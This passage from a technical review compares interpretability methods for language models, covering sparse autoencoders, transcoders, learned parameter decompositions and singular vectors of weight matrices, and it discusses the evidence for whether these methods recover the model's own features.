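Another group of latents lies partly along the unembedding matrix's singular vectors with the smallest singular values. These directions have little direct effect on the token scores, but a large component along them lengthens the activation. The final normalisation then shrinks the activation's other components, which makes the model's prediction less certain. Removing some of these latents changed the model's uncertainty much more than removing random ones, and most of the effect disappeared when the researchers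 held the normalisation fixed.

Other dense latents seem to change meaning with the context. In one passage, a pair of these latents separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering along such pairs pushed the model towards the topic the latent had corresponded to in that passage. A judge model usually rated the results unclear when it compared them with passages from other contexts. If the meaning of these latents does change with context, no fixed description of them would be correct.

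Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They also acknowledge that the individual directions may be wrong, since dense latents are often active together and many combinations would reconstruct the same activations. The retraining test is therefore good evidence that the dense subspace belongs to the model, but not that each latent in it is one of the model's own features. The test's result also means that looking only for sparse features would miss some of what the model represents.

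### Features that form curves and surfaces

Some concepts vary continuously, and their activations may lie along a curve or surface. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama 3.1 8B's activations for several such concepts. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

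An SAE can represent a loop with a few latents that together capture the whole plane, like the three directions in the triangle, or with many latents that each respond to a short stretch of the loop. If only one latent is active per point, eight evenly spaced directions around a circle leave an error of up to 38 per cent of the radius, and 64 directions reduce this to about 5 per cent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that if fewer latents can be active together than the feature has dimensions, the number of latents needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

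Real SAEs mostly do something in between, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Several redundant latents are active at each point, and each covers a different mixture of regions. The reconstruction still contains the shape, but it isn't visible in any single latent. Bhalla and colleagues recovered known shapes from artificial data by grouping latents based on which ones tend to be active together or to exclude one another. Similarity between decoder directions was not always enough to find the groups.

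They also use this to defend SAEs against the results on random seeds. A curve has many equally valid tilings, so two SAEs could describe the same shape with different latents. This is plausible for concepts such as colour and temperature, but it may not explain most of the disagreement between SAEs. The unstable latents in GPT-2 mainly responded to substrings, capital letters and punctuation, which don't obviously lie on curves. Accepting this defence also means giving up the idea that each latent is a feature, because only the group of latents has a fixed meaning.

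The concepts an SAE can find also depend on its encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space in which each latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK SAEs can handle more complicated regions, but they assume that concepts differ in angle and that each needs about the same number of latents.

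The researchers tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that identified a cluster perfectly when a flat boundary could separate it. When no flat boundary could, their best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at most 0.5. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained at least 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

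Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which responds to an activation's distance from learned reference points and can vary the number of active latents. It identified both kinds of cluster perfectly and did best on a small transformer trained on an artificial language and on a vision model. They don't present it as the best design in general, because it also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts. Their tests also use mutually exclusive concepts, whereas superposition concerns features that can be active together.

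Even so, the result limits what agreement between seeds can show. SAEs of the same design share assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and those assumptions could lead them to the same latents. Agreement between SAEs of different designs would be better evidence that a direction is one of the model's own features.

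## The case for learning a decomposition of the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations, but not the weights that produce them. The SVD decomposes the weights, but it divides them along perpendicular directions without regard to what the model does with the results. A third group of methods also decomposes the weights, but learns the decomposition from data. Transcoders do this only partly, since they learn what a layer does to its input, while parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices themselves.

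### Transcoders

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it is trained to predict what an MLP will add to the residual stream from the activation x that enters the MLP. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the transcoder's output, while keeping few latents active. Each latent's encoder direction therefore lies in the layer's input space and its decoder direction in the layer's output space, so a single latent describes something the layer does.

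Transcoders make connections between layers easier to trace. If one latent writes along d and a latent in a later layer reads along e, the first adds its activation times d · e to the second's input (ignoring normalisation), and d · e is the same for every input text. With SAEs before and after an MLP, the link between two latents runs through thousands of neurons and changes with the text. Cross-layer transcoders also give each latent a separate decoder direction for each of several layers.

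However, a transcoder replaces the layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder has a different form from the original network, so its latents are hard to relate to the actual weights. It is also much wider than the layer it imitates, and could produce the right outputs by a different computation. In the extreme, it could have one latent for every input in the training data. Researchers have also struggled to extend such methods to attention layers.

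### Cutting a matrix by its effects

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, decompose each weight matrix into parts of rank one:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads along v and writes along u, and Δ is the remainder. The researchers compare this to an SVD, except that there can be more parts than the matrix's rank. Training also selects parts for their effects on the model's output, so it accounts for later nonlinearities.

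The earlier matrix 2e₁f₁ᵀ + e₂f₂ᵀ, whose two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, shows why later nonlinearities matter. Suppose one ReLU neuron in the next layer reads along e₁ with a bias of −1.3, and another reads along e₂ with a bias of −0.7. When only the second feature is present, the matrix outputs 1.2 along e₁ and 1 along e₂, so the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.3. Removing 2e₁f₁ᵀ changes neither neuron's output, because its contribution is too small to activate the first neuron. Removing e₂f₂ᵀ when only the first feature is present also changes neither output, so one part is enough for each of these inputs. With the SVD, both terms are necessary when only the second feature is present, because removing either one reduces the second neuron's output to 0.

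### Parts that can be removed in any combination

To find such parts, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network that gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. They then run the model with every part scaled by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 stays fully on. A part with importance 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between, and the model's predictions should stay the same whatever the combination. This is stricter than requiring that all the unimportant parts can go at once. If two parts cancel each other out, for example, removing both does no harm but removing one does, so both count as important.

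Nobody can test every combination, so training draws some values of r at random and uses gradient ascent to search for others that do as much damage as possible. This search is why the method's name is adversarial parameter decomposition. The training objective adds up

- the change in the model's predictions under the random values of r,
- the change under the damaging ones,
- a penalty on the total importance, which keeps the number of important parts small,
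- a penalty on parts that are important often, and
- a penalty on the size of Δ.

The fourth term discourages parts that combine two jobs. The researchers noticed that some parts did one thing when the activation pointed along v and something unrelated when it pointed the opposite way, much like the singular vector for fire and ice in GPT-2 medium. For a part with importance 1 on n tokens of a batch, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 1,530 for one part that is important on 200 tokens, but totals about 1,330 for two parts that are important on 100 tokens each, so separating the jobs lowers the penalty.

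On its own, this penalty would also reward splitting a single job into ever narrower parts. The requirement that parts be removable is meant to prevent that. Suppose a matrix passes a two-dimensional plane through unchanged. Two perpendicular parts are enough to do this, but both are needed for most activations. Eight parts, each copying one of eight evenly spaced directions, would get a lower penalty if the model's activations lie along those directions, because only one part would be important at a time and it would give the right output alone. But with all eight on, the output is four times too large, so the objective rules this decomposition out.

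Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that their method avoids feature splitting in principle as well as in practice. The principle has a gap, which the earlier two-feature example of absorption exposes. There, the activation is either f₁ alone or f₁ + f₂, with f₁ and f₂ perpendicular. One decomposition of W has the parts (Wf₁)f₁ᵀ and (Wf₂)f₂ᵀ. Another has

(Wf₁)(f₁ − f₂)ᵀ and (W(f₁ + f₂))f₂ᵀ

The second pair also adds up to W on this plane. Only its first part responds to f₁ alone, and only its second part responds to f₁ + f₂, so in each case the other part can be on or off without any effect. The second pair needs one part per input, whereas the first pair needs two when both features are present. The training objective therefore favours the absorbed version, as an SAE's does. The advantage shrinks if the strengths of the features vary independently, because both parts then respond.

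The network that assigns importances is an eight-layer transformer. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model in the study. It takes as input the activations entering every weight matrix, at later tokens as well as earlier ones, so it assigns each part's importance using information that part's own layer does not have. The parts still have to come from the language model's weights, but the method relies on this separate network to determine when each one matters.

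### Earlier versions

The approach began in January 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition, by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues. It divided a whole network into components that add up to its weights, and on each batch kept only those that most influenced the output. Every component was as large as the network, so the method needed a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition, published in June 2025, introduced the rank-one parts, the learned importances and the random removals. The experiments in both papers used mainly toy models.

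*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the stochastic method to transformers and compared it with a truncated SVD. The test model had two attention layers with one head each, and its task was to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat what followed it. The learned decomposition needed fewer parts than the SVD to match the model's output. It used one part for each query and key matrix and for the first value matrix, and 11 for the second value matrix, which must encode the identity of one of 128 tokens. But the first layer's attention pattern did not closely match the original, so a decomposition can reproduce a model's output without reproducing every intermediate step.

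Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. In the first MLP, one part was active only on "Woods", and suppressing its direction made the model much less likely to predict "golf". The edit was narrow, since the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. But a part that responds to one name is easy to find when the decomposition only has to explain two sentences.

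### A whole language model

Goodfire's model has four layers, 67 million parameters and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices together into at most 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and an average of 205 were important per token.

The SVDs of the same matrices have up to 18,432 terms in total, so the learned decomposition used fewer parts overall than the SVD would, although some individual matrices may have more parts than their rank. One query matrix has only 15 parts. This weakens the argument that a decomposition needs more parts than the SVD provides, at least for a model this small. The benefit seems to come more from choosing the parts by their effects and letting them overlap.

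The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72 with every part switched on but Δ left out. It rose to 2.94 with only the parts of non-zero importance, a loss the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. Gao and colleagues reported a corresponding figure of 10 per cent for GPT-4 when they replaced one layer's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. This is encouraging for a method that replaces nearly the whole network, but the models are too different for the comparison to be strong evidence.

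The parts do not fully meet the central requirement. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 for deleting every weight matrix. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an extensive search can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that hardly matter, but they have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

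They compared their decomposition with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders in three ways:

- **Sparsity against reconstruction.** When they replaced all four MLPs at once, the decomposition had a lower loss at the same sparsity, whether they counted active parts or active parameters. But it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When all the methods had the same objective, this advantage disappeared, though the decomposition still coped better with being tested on an objective other than its own.
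- **Interpretability.** A language model saw several inputs that activated a part and one intruder that didn't, and had to pick the intruder. The parts scored about as well as normally trained transcoder latents, provided that only importances above 0.1 counted as active.
- **Splitting.** The researchers varied the room for parts from half to four times the usual amount, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their latents at both 4,000 and 32,000.

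The last result is the best evidence for the method, since SAEs and transcoders keep splitting features into finer ones as they grow. That result doesn't rule out absorption, because the absorbed decomposition in the example has the same number of parts as the faithful one.

Another weakness of the SVD is that researchers usually apply it to one attention head at a time, whereas most of the learned query and key parts had weight in every head of their layer. In layer 1, one query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It interacts strongly with two key parts, one for "it" and one for "there" and "here". Together they make the model attend from "is" to the start of "it is" or "there is". This mechanism is crude, and the model often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

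A test on "The princess lost her crown" shows what the adversarial search adds. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that were enough to raise this to 0.90. These parts form two paths, one that carries femaleness forward from "princess" and one that responds to the verb. But a damaging choice of which other parts to include lowered the probability to below 0.0005. When the team selected parts to withstand such choices, they needed 150, and a damaging choice still lowered the probability to 0.44. They expect the same problem wherever researchers look for small circuits by masking without an adversarial search. *Beyond Components* chose its masks without one, which is another reason not to read its small sets of singular directions as complete mechanisms.

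### Editing emoticons by hand

If a part does one job, changing its weights should change that job and little else. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part of layer 2's MLP output matrix that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that strongly promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

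As a baseline, they trained a low-rank update to the same matrix (a LoRA) to produce the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. With 10 training examples, the LoRA disturbed predictions in the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed predictions on text in general more. With 947 examples, the LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the task because the model had parts devoted to emoticons. The hand edit is good evidence that the edited part does what its label describes, but as an editing method it has an advantage mainly when training examples are scarce.

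### Tying each part to an activation feature

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone leave too many possible decompositions and that the model's activations can narrow the choice. (Cao also led the work on Tree SAEs.) Their activation-supported decomposition trains an SAE and a set of weight parts together. Each latent of the SAE, which reads the residual stream, acts as the switch for one part of the matrix:

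ŷ = s₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + s₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + s₃(v₃ · x)u₃ + …

Here x is the matrix's input, and s is 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the error in rebuilding the residual stream plus the error in predicting Wx. If the switches read the same directions as the parts, and training leaves out the residual stream error, the result is a transcoder for a single matrix.

The training signal comes from the matrix's own output and doesn't have to pass back through the later layers, which makes the method practical for larger models. But Cao and colleagues drop two of Goodfire's requirements, that the parts add up to the matrix and that unimportant parts be harmless when switched on. The result is closer to a transcoder than to a strict decomposition of the weights, so subtracting a part from the matrix may remove something the matrix never contained.

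They tested the methods on one matrix in each of three models: the MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small's first layer, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B, and an attention-output matrix in Qwen3 8B. The table shows the intruder scores, where guessing would score 0.2.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported decomposition | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
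| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial, counting only importances above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial with a local training signal, above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Cao and colleagues also deleted the parts with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature of a separately trained SAE, then measured what share of the total change in that SAE's features fell on the chosen one. In Qwen, this share was 5.3 per cent with the activation-supported method, 5.0 per cent with the transcoder, and 2.0 per cent with the adversarial method. These shares were 6.7, 2.5 and 0.9 times as high as for random deletions with the same methods. Most of the gap between the first two ratios therefore comes from the random baselines, and even the best edits mostly changed other features.

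In a further study, they decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and returned to the task about Mary, John and the drink. In inhibition head 8.6, they found a query part for prepositions and a key part for names and pronouns that responds more strongly to a second mention. Deleting both from the weights greatly reduced the head's attention to the repeated "John". Other parts were broader than the researchers wanted, and they found none specific to "Mary" in the name mover head they examined. Several parts for "a token after a name" also looked alike, possibly because of feature splitting.

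### Why the studies disagree about Goodfire's method

The studies' results on GPT-2 are closer than they appear from the headline scores. Goodfire's claim of comparable interpretability is based only on importances above 0.1. With the same cut-off, the adversarial method scores 0.53 on GPT-2 and the transcoder scores 0.54. The cut-off makes little difference on Gemma and Qwen, so the choice of metric can't explain the near-chance scores on those models.

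A difference in scope might explain the different results. Goodfire decomposed every attention and MLP matrix of a shallow model at once, while Cao and colleagues applied the method to a single matrix in much deeper models. If removing much of that matrix barely changes the model's predictions, an objective based on those predictions provides little signal for distinguishing good parts from bad. The last row of the table supports this explanation, since adding a local training signal raised the scores on both larger models, though they remained below those of the activation-supported method.

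Cao and colleagues also used different settings from Goodfire's. They split the GPT-2 matrix into 24,576 parts, or 32 for each dimension of the residual stream, while Goodfire's main run had about two per dimension. Their importance networks were smaller, and they used the same sparsity penalty for all three models. In Gemma, two randomly chosen parts of the adversarial decomposition shared, on average, 44 per cent of the kinds of token they responded to, compared with 3 per cent for the activation-supported method. Such high overlap suggests that training failed to separate the parts at all. Adjusting the penalty automatically did not fix the scores, but a run tuned for each model might still do better.

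Requiring parts to be removable may also conflict with interpretability in large models. When Cao and colleagues added a version of this requirement to their transcoder, the intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. They still think the requirement could be valuable, partly because it discourages splitting, but say that adapting it to their method would take substantial work. Goodfire's researchers list scaling beyond 67 million parameters as an open problem. A tuned decomposition of every matrix in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would show whether the low scores come from the method or from applying it to one matrix at a time.

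## Whether the two methods find the same features

The most direct test would be to train an SAE on a language model's activations, compute the singular vectors of the same model's weight matrices, and measure the cosine similarities between the two sets of directions. No published study seems to have done this. The available evidence comes from studies that compare other pairs of directions or use a looser test of whether two directions represent the same feature.

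### Baselines computed from activations

Cunningham and colleagues ran their automated interpretability test on 150 SAE latents and 150 of each of four other kinds of direction in the residual stream: individual coordinates, random directions, principal components, and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), along which the activations vary as independently of one another as possible. SAE latents clearly scored highest only in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had hardly any advantage. The researchers suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later features are hard to describe from the input text because their main role is to affect the output.

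These scores measure interpretability, and two different directions can be equally easy to describe, so the scores can't show whether the methods find the same features. The comparison also used principal components of recorded activations, so it doesn't test the singular vectors of weight matrices. Some of BERT's singular vectors overlap with principal components, but not closely enough to assume the result applies to singular vectors too.

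The closest study to the direct test is in biology. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on all 18 layers of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and compared their decoder directions with the top 50 SVD axes of each layer. Only 189 of 82,525 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any axis, and he calls the other 99.8 per cent "invisible to SVD". The axes appear to come from the activations too, since he scores them by the share of activation variance they explain.

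Each layer had about 4,600 latents and only 50 axes, so even if every axis had matched one latent perfectly, 98.9 per cent of the latents would have had no match. The actual figure of 99.8 per cent is only slightly higher. The counts for single layers are more informative. In the first layer, 41 latents matched, so most of the 50 axes may have had a close counterpart there. From the sixth layer on, between 2 and 12 latents matched in each layer. In this model, the main axes of the activations and the SAE's directions may agree fairly well at the start, but they mostly differ in later layers.

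### What a direct test would need

Several researchers have had what they needed to compare the two methods directly. Franco and colleagues had SAE directions and singular vectors for GPT-2 small, but used the SAE directions only as stand-ins for features when measuring how unevenly features are spread. Manvi and Tajreen decomposed the weights of Gemma 2 2B, which has many open SAEs, but did not compare the two methods. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* offers the SVD as a substitute for SAEs, but a substitute can be useful without finding the same directions. Cao and colleagues' activation-supported decomposition ties each part of a matrix to an SAE latent by design, so it can't show whether the parts and latents would match if found separately.

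Cosine similarities between SAE directions and a head's singular vectors would need a stricter baseline than random directions. SAE directions may lie mostly in the space the singular vectors span, in which case they would beat random directions without closely matching any single vector. A better baseline would be to rotate the singular vectors at random within that space, as Franco and colleagues did for attention scores. The test would also have to compare the directions a matrix reads from with encoder directions, and the directions it writes to with decoder directions. If the SAE has split a feature into several latents, a singular vector could match their shared component without being close to any one of them.

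### Eigenvectors that predict a latent

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, came at the question from the weights, using a modified kind of MLP. In a bilinear MLP, each neuron multiplies two readings of the input, (w · x)(v · x), and applies no other nonlinear function. Such layers perform almost as well as the gated MLPs in current language models, and their weights are much easier to analyse. The layer's output along any direction u is xᵀQx, where

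Q = c₁w₁v₁ᵀ + c₂w₂v₂ᵀ + c₃w₃v₃ᵀ + …

and each c is the amount that a neuron writes along u. Averaging Q with its transpose makes it symmetric without changing the output. Its eigenvectors q are then perpendicular, and the output becomes

λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + λ₃(q₃ · x)² + …

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are also its singular vectors, so this eigendecomposition is an SVD of the weights for one chosen output direction, u. It can predict an SAE latent's activation only if u is the latent's encoder direction.

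Pearce and colleagues tested this on three small language models, with SAEs trained on the MLP's output, by measuring how well the eigenvectors predicted each latent's activation. The correlation between predicted and actual activation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and was above 0.75 for most latents with two. The fit improved a great deal when they trained the SAEs for longer, although other measures of SAE quality hardly changed. These results are encouraging because SAEs are trained without using the MLP's weights.

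However, these correlations cover only inputs where the latent was active, so they measure how well the eigenvectors predict the strength of an active latent, not whether a latent is active. A correlation of 0.75 also leaves 44 per cent of the variance unexplained. The eigenvectors themselves depend on the SAE, because its output direction determines which matrix is decomposed.

Their main example, which they say they cherry-picked, is a latent in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. It is active on words such as "not" and "never", and promotes words such as "good" and "safe". It activates only when the input contains both a negation and a feature that would otherwise lead to a word like "bad". The matrix Q for this latent has a large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and a large negative one, −0.66. Together, their eigenvectors predict the latent's activation with a correlation of 0.76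 when it is active.

In a simplified version, the output is 2(a · x)(b · x), where a is the direction for negation, b is the direction for negative sentiment, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. The eigenvectors of Q are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. A negation alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. When both features are present in equal amounts, only the first eigenvector responds. The eigenvectors predict the output perfectly, but their absolute cosine similarity with a and b is only 0.71. The two methods can therefore give different directions for what the layer reads even when their predictions of when a latent is active match. Pearce and colleagues expect the perpendicular eigenvectors to be harder to interpret when a latent depends on many of them.

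### Reading SAE latents through the weights

Few language models have bilinear MLPs. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of two ordinary models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, to work out the role of each SAE latent. They multiplied the latent's encoder direction by the token embeddings to see which input tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to see which output tokens it promotes. Millidge and Black also used the unembedding matrix in this way to interpret singular vectors. Liu and Deng then passed the decoder directions through the query and key matrices of the next layer.

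The researchers classed a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominated the scores. Judged by the tokens they promote, an average of 24 per cent of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B passed. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which were set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through each model. The pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama, almost no early latents promoted a coherent set of output tokens, but many matched a coherent set of input tokens. In the last layer, more than half promoted a coherent set of output tokens. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens, the share of latents that passed was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle.

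Liu and Deng backed this up with a causal test, removing semantic latents one at a time and measuring the change in the score of the token each promoted most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents with decoder directions of similar length. Some of this change is expected, since subtracting a direction that promotes a token should lower that token's score, but the result also shows that later layers don't cancel the effect.

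The attention results are more relevant to singular vectors, because a head's score between two decoder directions is a sum of one term for each singular pair of its QK matrix. Liu and Deng looked for latents that would send more than 95 per cent of some head's attention to ten other latents. Removing one of these from the model changed that head's attention more than removing a comparable latent, by median factors of 43 to 2,161. This is good evidence that the next layer's weights respond to particular SAE directions. But the study doesn't split the scores by singular pair, so it doesn't show whether a high score comes from one pair or dozens.

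### A model with known directions

All these studies treat SAE latents as the model's features, an assumption that may be wrong. A fairer comparison needs a model whose feature directions researchers already know. Pearce and colleagues studied one such model, a small image classifier trained to recognise pictures similar to one particular handwritten "1" or to its negative. A single eigenvector of the weights recovered the target picture.

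Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a testbed from a language model trained on children's stories. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token, so its output is a sum of eight known directions, which is the form an SAE assumes. The neurons are also easy to interpret. Descriptions of them predicted with 87 per cent accuracy whether they were active, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

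The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of the MLPs. Both had 8,192 latents, eight of them active at a time. As in Conjecture's test with planted directions, they averaged the best cosine similarity for each known direction, here the neurons' output directions:

| Learned directions | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoder output directions | 0.709 |
| SAE decoder directions | 0.465 |
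| SAE encoder directions | 0.410 |

The transcoder's score is 52.6 per cent higher than the SAE decoder's. The best match among 8,192 random directions would average about 0.24, so the SAE did learn something about the neurons, but it did not come close to recovering most of them. The ranking stayed the same at other sparsity levels and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. The transcoder also scored higher in versions where its rule for choosing active latents differed from the MLP's, so having the same form as this MLP does not seem to fully explain its advantage.

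This result counts against SAEs trained on MLP outputs, since the data met their central assumption and the dictionary had the right size. Korznikov and colleagues think an SAE can reach a low reconstruction error with directions the model doesn't use. A transcoder has less freedom because it also has to predict from the MLP's input when each direction is active. However, the evidence comes from a very small model and depends on treating each neuron as one feature. If some neurons nearly always fire together, an SAE might reasonably merge them into one feature.

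Nobody seems to have tried the SVD on this testbed, but it would probably do badly on the MLPs. An output matrix with 256 rows has at most 256 output singular vectors, while the model writes along 8,192 directions. If those directions are spread roughly at random, their best matches among the singular vectors would have an average cosine similarity of about 0.19. The weights do contain the correct directions, though, since each neuron's output direction is a column of the matrix.

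### Transcoder latents that are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that transcoders learn many features that match individual neurons, even though neurons in ordinary models are supposed to be poor candidates for features because so many are polysemantic. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a latent as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

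Each neuron in these models has two input directions, one for the gate and one for the value the gate multiplies. A strongly active neuron behaves much like a neuron in a bilinear MLP, and it responds most to the sum of the two directions or to their difference, depending on the sign of its output. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. These single-neuron sums and differences have the same form as the eigenvectors in the negation example.

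In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 6 per cent of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37 per cent in the largest. They were much more active than other latents, so they accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all latent activations. They were rare in the early layers. For the typical neuron feature, the neuron's activation almost perfectly predicted whether the latent was active, with a score of at least 0.977, where guessing would score 0.5.

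Three further tests suggest that neuron features are the most reliable part of a transcoder:

- **Random seeds.** In transcoders with about 32,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 9,800 latents reappeared when training started from a different seed, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million latents, 22,000 reappeared, just under half of them neuron features.
- **Local behaviour.** The researchers compared how small changes to the input affect the output of the MLP and of the transcoder. The two agreed only modestly, with a similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same figure, and the other latents alone gave 0.05.
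- **Distance from the start.** In TopK transcoders, the encoder directions of the other latents had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while neuron features had moved almost completely away from theirs.

The third result is less general, since most active latents did move in a JumpReLU transcoder. The starting directions also have a large effect. When training began from the neurons' own directions, the share of latents whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Many different dictionaries can therefore approximate the same MLP equally well.

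*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early study of SAEs, seems to contradict these findings, but much of the apparent conflict arises because one study counts latents and the other counts activations. The early study found that about 92 per cent of latents were spread over many neurons and only 4 per cent lay mostly along one. That 4 per cent is not far below the 6 per cent of the dictionary in the smallest Gemma model. The thresholds are also close, since the early study's cut-off for the second group, 35 per cent of the squared decoder weights, corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.59.

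Transcoders still find some things that neurons don't. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that respond to particular two-word phrases, the transcoder latent they chose was most active on the right phrase in 76 per cent of cases, while neurons almost never were. For the colour red, one layer of Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into latents that responded only to red. The researchers are unsure how far the model itself represents such combinations.

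These results connect learned dictionaries more closely to the weights, but through neurons instead of singular vectors. This makes sense for an MLP, whose activation function gives neurons a special role that the SVD does not account for. Attention heads have no such neurons, so the MLP results provide little evidence about whether SAE latents match the singular vectors of heads.

### SAEs with nearly perpendicular latents

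Training can also push an SAE's decoder directions towards being orthogonal, as singular vectors are. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) added a penalty on the squared dot product between every pair of decoder directions. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, froze its decoder, and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems, so that all the information in the residual stream had to pass through the SAE.

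Without the penalty, the decoder directions overlapped the most, which suggests that an SAE doesn't arrive at perpendicular directions by itself. Stronger penalties reduced the overlap without significantly changing the model's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems. The researchers also replaced latents for first names with other latents. For example, when they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer. They report that such swaps were cleaner with the penalty.

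The SAE's 65,536 directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, but their small overlaps add up. In 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between that many directions can't fall below about 0.02, which is almost exactly what random directions would give. If a simple linear readout measured every latent after a change to one of them, the squared changes in all the others would total, on average, at least 27 times the squared change in that one. The SAE avoids most of this interference by keeping only the 20 largest values.

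The penalty is more closely connected to singular vectors than Miller and colleagues discuss. For directions of length 1, it is smallest when they are spread evenly through the space. Under the same condition, according to Franco and colleagues' theorem, a head's singular vectors lie exactly along the features it detects. In the fine-tuned models, the activations entering the next layer are sums of known decoder directions. The researchers trained versions with four penalty strengths, including zero. If the theorem applies, the singular vectors of the next layer's heads should lie closer to the decoder directions when the penalty is stronger, though the effect may be weak because the heads had learned most of their weights before the SAE was added.

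## Which method serves better in use

A direction can be useful even if it isn't one of the model's own features. To detect harmful requests, for example, we only need a direction that separates them from harmless ones. On several tasks of this kind, simpler methods have usually performed better than SAEs. Researchers have rarely tested singular vectors on these tasks.

### Detecting a known concept

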